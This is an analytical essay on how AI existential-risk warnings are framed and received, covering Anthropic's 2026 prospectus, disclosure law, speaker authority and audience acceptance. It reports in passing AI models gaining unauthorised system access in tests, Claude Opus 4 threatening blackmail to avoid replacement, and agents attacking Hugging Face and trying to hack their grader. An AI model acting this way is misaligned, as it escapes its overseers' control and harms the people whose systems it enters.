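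Both reactions are reasonable, because they use different standards. The journalists were comparing the filing with other prospectuses, which don't mention the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, who believes the danger is serious, was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say. In September, for example, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, and a sentence about concerns that people have raised is mild by comparison.

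His complaint applies better to what Anthropic says about extinction than to what it says about nearer dangers, which it describes more directly. The company writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, though Mills reports that the company found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

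#### From harm to people to harm to the business

In the passages that reporters quote, dangers to people are usually presented as dangers to the company. If models improve faster than safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". An accident at another developer is also a risk to the company, because it could bring harsh regulation for everybody. Even Claude's possible sentience is presented this way. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic expects that wide acceptance of AI sentience could lead to new rules and public pressure, and it lists accusations of "digital slavery" among its commercial risks.

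The referent object therefore changes partway through many of these passages, from the public to the shareholders' money. A coder should record both, and should be careful with the code "regulation". In Biden's executive order, regulation was a remedy for risk, but in a risk factor it is often one of the harms, so counting the word would make Anthropic look much keener on new laws than the text justifies.

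A company can describe the same activity as both an asset and a danger. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. But Anthropic also warns that this process could pass flaws from one model to the next in ways that people would find hard to detect or repair. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company wants investors' money to make AI more autonomous, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. The two descriptions are consistent, since many profitable things are dangerous, but an analyst who had to code the activity as either an asset or a threat would lose one of them.

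Second-hand accounts of the filing differ on whether AI models have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Mills reports a warning that they have, including Anthropic's own models. IBTimes UK reports that the concern is about future systems and that Anthropic does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Mills's account fits better with Anthropic's May 2025 description of tests in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. An analyst who relied on the IBTimes UK account would code a past event as a forecast.

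### How disclosure law shapes the wording

American companies must describe the material factors that make their shares speculative or risky to buy. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If a registration statement is misleading or omits a material fact it should have contained, buyers who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Unnecessary warnings seldom get anyone into trouble, so lawyers include almost every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common.

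The courts have also made lawyers careful not to describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook once told investors that somebody might misuse its users' data, when the company already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Investors sued, a federal appeals court let much of their case proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding it. This caution is probably one reason Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A careful lawyer would advise such wording, though it may sound like a confession.

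The law also limits what companies can say outside the prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1. The notice is a few sentences long and cites Rule 135, which allows a company to publish only basic facts about a planned offering. The lack of warnings in the notice is therefore not significant.

In a risk factor, the speaker tells buyers about a danger but hopes they will buy anyway, and can use the disclosure as a defence if things go wrong. This differs from a securitising move, in which the speaker wants the audience to accept emergency measures against the danger. None of Vuori's five purposes quite fits a risk factor. It is closer to the consent form that a patient signs before surgery, where the surgeon lists death as a possible complication without asking anybody to cancel the operation.

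Extinction is an odd risk to disclose to investors. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The possibility doesn't help an investor choose between Anthropic and a soap manufacturer, because the soap manufacturer's shares would be worthless too. A smaller disaster that bankrupted only Anthropic would matter far more to that choice.

People following the planned offering had noticed the problem before the filing appeared. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) attempted its own draft of the risk factor. The State of AI, a website about the industry, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, liability and damage to its reputation. That was mostly right, although Anthropic also kept the direct phrase about humanity.

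The legal purpose also determines who receives the warning. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to anyone but investors, and he wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) similarly complains that people can choose whether to buy the shares but cannot opt out of the danger. Both are fair criticisms of how governments divide up the duty to inform, but they are weaker as criticisms of the document, which does what the law requires.

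### What followed the filing

Anthropic amended the S-1 on 2 November and proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. It sold about 980 million shares, instead of the planned 825 million, at $83 each (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first offering. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, the first day of trading. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

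This does not show whether investors liked the warnings or ignored them. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of a year earlier, which is enough to explain a lot of enthusiasm. Isolating the effect of the risk section would require seeing how the share price moved when the section appeared, but the shares were not yet trading. Mowshowitz mentions that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4 per cent around that time, but he attributes this to disappointing third-quarter growth.

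On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This seems to go further than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible as long as Anthropic stays confident in its systems, so the promise will be tested only when it loses that confidence and a competitor is about to overtake it.

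Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote them on ordinary matters. But The Tech Portal also reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within twelve months. Commitments of that size put the company under business pressure however its shareholders vote.

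The prospectus may also reach readers it was not written for. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. The risk section helps protect Anthropic against shareholder claims that it hid the danger, but the advocacy groups' lawyers could quote the same pages as evidence that Anthropic knew about the danger.

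### Are the warnings marketing?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, argued in April 2026 that warning of existential risk is an industry strategy. Such warnings can advertise the product, burden small rivals and distract people from harms that AI already causes. The journalist Garrison Lovely and others reply that the warnings are older than the firms and invite regulation, which companies normally try to avoid.

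Lovely's side is right that the warnings are old. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". So the firms did not invent the danger to sell chatbots. But a company can sincerely believe an old idea and still publicise it because doing so is good for business.

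The argument about regulation is weaker because it depends on the kind of regulation. An established firm may welcome a licensing system that keeps newcomers out but fight a law that makes it pay for damage.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "strategy". It can mean that executives promote a danger they do not believe in, or only that they believe in the danger and have noticed how useful it can be. Evidence about the first claim often does not affect the second.

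#### Private statements

Private statements are probably the best evidence of what executives believe. If executives privately dismissed the risk of extinction they warned about in public, the critics would have a very strong case. Lawsuits sometimes make such statements public. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI revealed a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

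The email matches what Altman had published three months earlier, which supports the view that he was sincere. But it may also have been a sales pitch, because he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and whose help he wanted. Messages between colleagues who have nothing to sell each other would be better evidence.

#### Lobbying records

Lobbying records show what a company does when it faces an actual rule. In the United States, lobbyists have to disclose their clients, their income from each one and the bills they worked on, but not which side they took, so researchers also need letters to legislators and leaked papers.

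In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A month later *Time* magazine published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This gives the critics some support, since the company was asking for regulation in general while resisting a particular case of it. But the European high-risk category mainly covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the paper is weak evidence of whether Altman believed that AI could cause human extinction.

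Anyone who argues that "the industry" has a strategy needs to explain why two of its leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, responded so differently to a Californian bill in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The heads of both companies had signed the same one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI the year before.

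#### Changes of tone before a share sale

A change of tone before a share sale is evidence of whether executives think warnings of danger attract investors. We should expect their warnings to investors to grow stronger as the sale approaches if they think so, and to soften if they think danger frightens buyers away. Neither change would reveal what executives believe about the danger itself, because a sincere person under commercial pressure might soften a warning just as a cynic would.

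Three texts from the autumn of 2026 show how Anthropic's tone varied:

| Text | How it presents the danger | What it asks or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", 12 September | Something could go "seriously wrong" before safety research catches up | The industry should slow down, perhaps for a year or two |
| Prospectus, 26 October | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about existential risk | Nothing from the reader; a slowdown only if the whole industry takes part, on Mowshowitz's reading |
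| Amodei's statement, 19 November | Misuse, economic disruption and loss of control | Anthropic will take as long as it needs |

Amodei published the essay more than three months after Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft, so the company was not toning down everything it said before the sale. Its prospectus was milder, which counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory. If the prospect of extinction attracted investors, the company would have had good reason to emphasise it in the document they read.

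The law explains some of this difference, since a risk section is a poor place to promote a company. The founders had more freedom in their letter, where they wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and presented Anthropic as a company that exists partly to prevent the ill. In that passage, the danger comes from the product's power, and the company's care is a reason to trust it with the money. These are two kinds of economic-asset framing, though the founders may believe what they wrote.

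Three texts of different types are too few to establish a trend, and other events also affected the tone. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and Amodei might have written his essay that month even if Anthropic had had no shares to sell.

A better test would compare documents of the same type. Semafor reports that OpenAI's lawyers are also working on a listing. If OpenAI's prospectus contains a similar sentence about humanity, lawyers probably shaped much of the wording in Anthropic's. Anthropic will also have to update its risk factors in its annual reports, under much the same rules, but it will no longer have a first share sale to complete. If the sentence about existential risk is blunter there, that would suggest the company was holding back in October.

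## How to judge a speaker's authority to declare an emergency

Few listeners can check a warning of catastrophe for themselves, so they also judge the person who gives it. The Copenhagen School counts the speaker's position of authority among the "facilitating conditions" that help a claim of emergency succeed. Wæver adds that this authority need not be official and never guarantees success. For AI, it helps to distinguish four sources of authority: office, expertise, reputation and control over the feared technology.

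When a tank at a chemical plant leaks, different people usually hold different kinds of authority. The mayor can order an evacuation. A university toxicologist knows what the gas does to lungs. The local doctor may know little about the gas, but her patients have trusted her for thirty years. The plant manager controls the tank, so he knows how bad the leak is and can close the valve.

AI is unusual because the heads of the leading companies have both expert knowledge of the technology and control over it. They see new models before anyone else does, and they decide what to train next. But they hold no public office, so they cannot order a rival to stop. They also own shares in their companies, which gives listeners a reason to wonder whether their warnings are marketing.

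A speaker who controls the source of the danger also faces the awkward reply that they could shut it off themselves. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said in September 2026 that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could control AI's pace without a regulatory framework (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). The usual answer is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). They might be better off if they all slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses its place to a competitor.

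This is a decent reason not to stop altogether, but it does not excuse a company from taking less drastic steps on its own. In 1974, about two years before the American government issued guidelines, a group of leading molecular biologists held off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA and asked colleagues to do the same. Like the AI executives, they had expertise and control but no public office, though they had no investors to answer to.

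The authority to say that a danger exists, which a toxicologist might have, is different from the authority to decide what everybody must do about it, which a mayor might have. Much of the hostility to AI executives is about whether they should decide the response, even when it sounds like disbelief in the danger.

### Five questions about a speaker

1. Mandate. Who gave the speaker the right to decide this matter, and can they take it away?
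2. Knowledge. What can the speaker see that others cannot, and does the warning stay within it?
3. Interest. What does the speaker gain or lose if people believe the warning?
4. Consistency. Has the speaker said the same thing before, to other audiences, and acted on it?
5. Recognition. Which audiences accept that the speaker is entitled to make this claim, and which refuse?

A warning can be true even when there are good reasons to doubt the speaker. A plant manager who owns shares and has lied in the past may still be right that a tank is leaking.

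### The contest of July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, two of his co-founders at Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. The signatories claimed to know something the public didn't, and left governments to decide whether to slow development.

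Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests the regulatory setting may explain it. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. The employees were therefore writing to a government that had already shown it could hold back a model.

Amodei was blunter on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI has been helping to build its successors, which makes progress much faster. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposes three steps:

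- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also says he did not want a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares using them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for his company, which has been building stronger models since then.

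He claims the right to commit Anthropic and to propose a plan for everyone else. He concedes that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

His rivals backed him within hours. TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right." Their agreement is some evidence that the danger is real, because a competitor could have gained by calling the warning hysterical. It is weaker evidence for the remedy,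 since a slowdown could protect companies already ahead.

#### The refusals

Trump replied on 14 September that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that it was unclear which rules he meant, but the export controls of that summer partly support his claim to have such power.

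In the same post, Trump described a different emergency. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and told traitors and leakers to beware. This is a securitising move in the threat-based grammar, and it puts some people who warn about AI on the side of the threat. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a similar move more politely when he told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, America would lose the race to China, "and that is a threat to every single American".

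Vice-President Vance acknowledged that AI has risks but questioned the companies' motives, saying that firms begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

The Chinese government was no keener. On the day of Trump's post, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, which saw Amodei's proposed slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance. Trump had said that the campaign against AI helped only China, so he and the newspaper each rejected the speaker by placing him on the other side.

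Other critics agreed that the danger was real but rejected the speaker. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees with him that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. On the right, more than 60 of Trump's allies had already asked him in May to require government approval for potentially dangerous models. In their letter, quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they also attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. A coder who recorded only whether each critic sided with Amodei would miss how many of them wanted stricter control of AI than Trump did.

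#### The Security Council

On 23 September Altman, Amodei and others briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Council has formal authority that the executives lack, because the UN Charter allows it to determine that something threatens international peace and then impose measures on states. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, so the threat need not be military. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said the danger of AI losing control falls "squarely within the Security Council's mandate".

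The executives spoke as guests, however, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with his ministry's impatience nine days earlier. Altman used his authority as an expert to deny that he should have the authority to decide, saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

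Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had a different kind of authority because the agents had attacked his company. In Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he says that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. He also says that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever". Amodei had used the same attack to argue for slowing down. Both conclusions suited the speakers' businesses, but both could be right.

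### Four speakers

| | Amodei, chief executive | Yoshua Bengio, independent scientist | Jacob Coxon, departing employee | Trump, head of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Over one company | To advise, through a UN panel | None | Wide legal powers, in one country |
| Knowledge | Direct, including unreleased models | Deep, but from outside the companies | Direct, but partial and soon out of date | Second-hand, through officials |
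| Interest | Shares, and Anthropic's reputation for safety | Reputation and research funding | A lost job against public attention | Growth, rivalry with China, his own freedom to act |
| Consistency | Mixed | Good since 2023 | Good, on a short record | Poor in words, better in deeds |
| Recognition | Rivals and the UN, but not the president | The UN and many scientists | Press and public | American institutions, but not other states |

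Amodei's record became easier to judge on 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can work on its successor, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This fits what he says about competition, since he accepts a longer wait only if his rivals have to wait too.

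Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so nobody can hold him to them. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman with a bill to ban superintelligence, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

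Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and co-chairs a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. He told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He has no AI company to promote, though he founded a nonprofit that works on safer AI and needs donors who share his concern. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, thinks such fears are badly exaggerated, so expertise does not settle the matter. An analyst who cites Bengio as an authority should explain why she trusts his judgement over LeCun's.

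Coxon is the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September. Alberto credits his tweet and resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, and says it is irrelevant whether they were part of an orchestrated campaign. It is relevant to this checklist, because a campaign would change the answer to the question about the speaker's interests. Giving up a good job is evidence that Coxon is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

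We also hear from only some of those who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. We can therefore infer little about what other former employees think from their silence.

Trump has the strongest mandate of the four but the least consistent message. On 2 July he said "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Goddard, 2026, *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible*). After the attack on Hugging Face he told a reporter "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*), but by September there were no guardrails other than the president himself.

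Trump's administration did more than the September post suggests. Klare (2026) describes an executive order and a memorandum from June that signalled a more cautious approach to AI. That month, Axios (2026) asked Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, and he answered "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". A plausible explanation is that he accepts controls on AI as long as he can apply and lift them himself.

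### Testing the argument as well as the speaker

Securitisation theory asks whether an audience accepts a warning, and leaves open whether it should. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, address the second question with a test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He distinguishes communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding by giving reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way through bargaining, authority or hidden agendas. A speaker who wants understanding makes three claims, and listeners can challenge each of them:

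- Truth: the facts that the speaker takes for granted are correct.
- Truthfulness: the speaker means what he says.
- Rightness: what he says or proposes is legitimate under the norms that apply.

If the plant manager shouts that everybody must leave, we can ask whether the tank is leaking, whether he believes it is, and whether he has the authority to order people out of their homes.

Westerstrand and her colleagues apply the test to what they call the existential threat argument, which holds that an AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They conclude that the argument fails all three parts of the test.

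#### Truth

They trace the argument to reductionism, the belief that intelligence arises from the matter of the brain and that engineers could therefore, in principle, reproduce it. They reply, in agreement with the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, that seeing and reasoning are things a whole person does, and that it makes no sense to attribute them to a brain. They add that intelligence depends on having a body and a life among other people, while language models only calculate which words are likely to occur together.

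Even if this account of understanding is correct, the danger depends on what a machine can do. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without having a social life. The researchers ask whether the 2008 financial crisis happened at the level of atoms. Nobody could explain it at that level, but bankers caused it without such an explanation, and engineers may likewise build very capable machines without a correct theory of mind.

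The researchers also treat the 2023 extinction statement as an example of the argument, although it does not say how AI would cause extinction. They accept that people could create an existential risk by putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

According to the paper, submitted in November 2023, AI can't pose an existential risk by itself any more than any other material object can. The evidence has changed since then. Unlike other material objects, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 chose targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei admits that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, so the incident does not show that extinction is likely. But it does make loss of control much harder to dismiss as a conceptual confusion.

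#### Truthfulness

The evidence here is mainly about the speakers' interests. Company heads would benefit from the technology they warn about, OpenAI lobbied to weaken European rules, and Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause while investing in his own AI company. The researchers also criticise Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the UN that the extinction statement was an "expert consensus" while his government planned to make Britain an AI superpower.

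They concede that they cannot see anybody's motives and that some speakers are sincere, so their conclusion about the "untruthfulness of the proponents" is too strong. A speaker's interest is a reason to check what they say. People without a company to promote, such as Bengio, give the same warning.

Habermas thought that speakers can show their sincerity only by acting consistently, not by argument. By that standard, there is more evidence now than in 2024. Anthropic's delay of its next model is evidence of sincerity, and its 14-day wait is slight evidence. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

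#### Rightness

The researchers object that the argument relies on Western norms and on longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future. Meanwhile, the benefits of AI go mostly to rich countries, and poorly paid workers in Kenya label the data.

People can oppose extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone alive today, in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco. The researchers' attack on individual rights as a Western idea also weakens their complaint about discrimination, since people usually object to discrimination by appealing to such rights. Their best point is about consultation, because Amodei's plan puts companies first and authoritarian governments last, and leaves out most of the world's population. He writes that society must have a say, but he does not explain how a Kenyan data worker would get one.

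### People without a hearing

The Danish political scientist Lene Hansen raised a more basic problem in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000). If an issue becomes a security problem only when somebody declares it one, the theory leaves out the insecurity of people who cannot speak. Her main example is honour killing in Pakistan. A woman who asked for protection from her family could provoke the attack she feared or face prosecution for adultery, so the women in most danger had the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

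Hansen adds that some dangers go unnoticed because they are treated as part of larger categories. The Copenhagen School looks for groups with a clear collective identity, such as nations and religions, so it can miss dangers to women, who are spread across all of them.

Both points apply to people whom AI has already harmed. Somebody who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved. Those who do find out have little else in common, and a campaign to save humanity includes them only as members of the species. In October 2023, before the British prime minister's AI safety summit, 122 organisations wrote to him to object that industry was dominating the discussion. The victim who addressed the Security Council three years later was a co-founder of a technology company.

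An analyst who studies only declared emergencies can miss people who are already being harmed. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The parents protested for years with little effect, and some lost their homes. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament eventually took up their case, and the government resigned in January 2021. The parents needed compensation and a fair hearing, which ordinary politics can provide, rather than emergency powers. But an analyst looking only for claims of emergency would have overlooked them. For any warning, she should therefore also ask who is already being harmed, whether any of them has spoken, and what they would risk by speaking.

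## How to test whether audiences accepted the claim

A securitising move succeeds only if the audience accepts it, but the Copenhagen School says little about who the audience is or what counts as acceptance. An analyst can therefore choose whichever audience gives the result she expected.

Suppose a head teacher smells gas and wants to close the school for a week. The governors must authorise the closure. The parents cannot veto it, but they can make her job much harder if they think she is panicking. The bus drivers have no formal say, but the pupils cannot get home early unless the drivers turn up. Any of these people might believe there is a leak and still think a week is too long.

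### Who has to agree

Thierry Balzacq distinguishes moral support, which comes from the public, from formal support, which comes from the body that can authorise the measure. When the two conflict, formal support usually matters more, as it did in Tony Blair's parliamentary vote on Iraq.

*The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2022) reviews longer lists proposed by other scholars. Mark Salter separates elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings, each with its own way of persuading people. He uses them to explain why Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism, failed in 2003. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee supported the plan, but the Senate rejected it. Salter counts the Senate as the popular audience, but that label is odd because the Senate controls budgets. A simpler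 explanation is that the plan lost the formal support it needed.

Wertman and Kaunert object that such lists could grow indefinitely and do not explain why one group's consent is essential and another's optional. They propose a legal audience, whose consent the law requires, and a political audience, whose consent somebody in the process thinks necessary even though the law does not. In 1981 the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin had an Iraqi nuclear reactor destroyed without telling Washington in advance. In 2007 a later prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had a Syrian reactor destroyed, but he cared a great deal about whether the Americans would object. The law was the same in both cases, but the Americans were a political audience for Olmert because he thought he needed their consent.

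This definition is useful for analysing AI executives. Dario Amodei needs no government's permission to slow down Anthropic, but he thinks a long slowdown requires his rivals' agreement, so those rivals are a political audience for his warnings. However, the definition depends on what the speaker privately thinks. A speaker who fails to persuade someone can claim afterwards that this person's consent never mattered, and the analyst may be unable to check that claim until memoirs are published.

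Audiences can also change what they are asked to accept. *Agents without agency*, a review of 32 empirical studies, concludes that theorists should treat the audience as an active agent. *Social Securitization Theory* likewise describes the audience as contributing to both the idea of the threat and the choice of policy. In Wertman and Kaunert's account of July 1914, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister and chief of staff wanted a war against Serbia. Only the emperor could legally approve one, but he insisted on having the support of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza. Tisza agreed on condition that the government first send Serbia an ultimatum. Because audiences bargain like this, an analyst needs a verdict of "partly accepted" as well as "accepted" and "rejected".

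The security scholar Murphy thinks an audience can be both passive and decisive. He compares it to a congregation, which receives the priest's call but still has to answer "amen".

Rita Floyd would drop the audience from the analysis. She thinks including it reflects Ole Wæver's view of how politics ought to work more than how it does work. She has a point when officials act in secret or already have the powers they need. In 2026, for example, American officials used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, without first having to convince the public. But most of the measures proposed to prevent human extinction would require new laws or treaties, which need votes to pass.

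Wertman and Kaunert say that acceptance means the audience agrees with, or at least does not oppose, both the claim about the threat and the measures against it. Paul Roe calls these two stages identification and mobilisation. "Not oppose" is a reasonable standard for a body with a veto, because its silence lets the measure go ahead, but it is much too lenient for the public, because it would count everyone who has never heard of the issue as accepting the claim.

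### Six audiences for warnings about AI

| Audience | What it can give | Evidence of acceptance | What can look like acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Moral support | Poll answers, votes for candidates who promise controls | Anger about jobs or data centres |
| Legislators | Formal support | Votes for exceptional powers | Votes for ordinary regulation |
| Ministers and presidents | Formal support | Speeches that repeat the claim, followed by orders | Politeness towards experts |
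| Investors | Money | Prices that move when a warning appears | A reaction to poor sales |
| Engineers | Labour | Refusals to work, resignations | Objections to a particular customer |
| Foreign governments | Formal support at home | Matching limits on their own companies | A wish to slow a rival |

Engineers hold no office, but they are an audience worth persuading because they can refuse to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. The employees were objecting to military work rather than to the risk of extinction, but the case shows that engineers can have power.

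Share prices can show whether investors expect governments to restrict AI. If a warning made restrictions much more likely, shares in chipmakers ought to fall. Share prices are less useful for showing whether investors expect extinction, because it would wipe out every company alike. Interest rates may be more informative about that. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expected to die soon would save less, which would push real interest rates up. But such a rise would be difficult to interpret, because the economists would also expect it if AI were about to make everybody rich.

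### What the polls measure

A poll can measure moral support if the question matches the claim. For AI, the analyst needs to distinguish between concern, support for regulation, and support for exceptional measures.

A person can be worried about AI and think that existing law deals with it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements in the European Union depended largely on whether people thought current policy went far enough. Other people want rules without being worried, and those who want rules may not want a ban. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a representative American survey from 2023, measures perceived risk separately from support for soft and strong forms of governance.

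American polls from 2025 by the Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute illustrate the difference:

| Quantity | Question | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned or more excited | Pew, 5,023 adults, June 2025 | 50% more concerned than excited |
| Regulation | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 3,128 adults, April to May 2025 | 80% yes |
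| Exceptional measures | Whether superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be developed | Future of Life Institute, 2,000 adults, September to October 2025 | 64% chose one of these |

More people want rules for AI than are mainly concerned about it. But the three polls used different samples and asked about different things, so we cannot subtract one percentage from another. To find out how many worried people also want a ban, a pollster has to ask the same people both questions.

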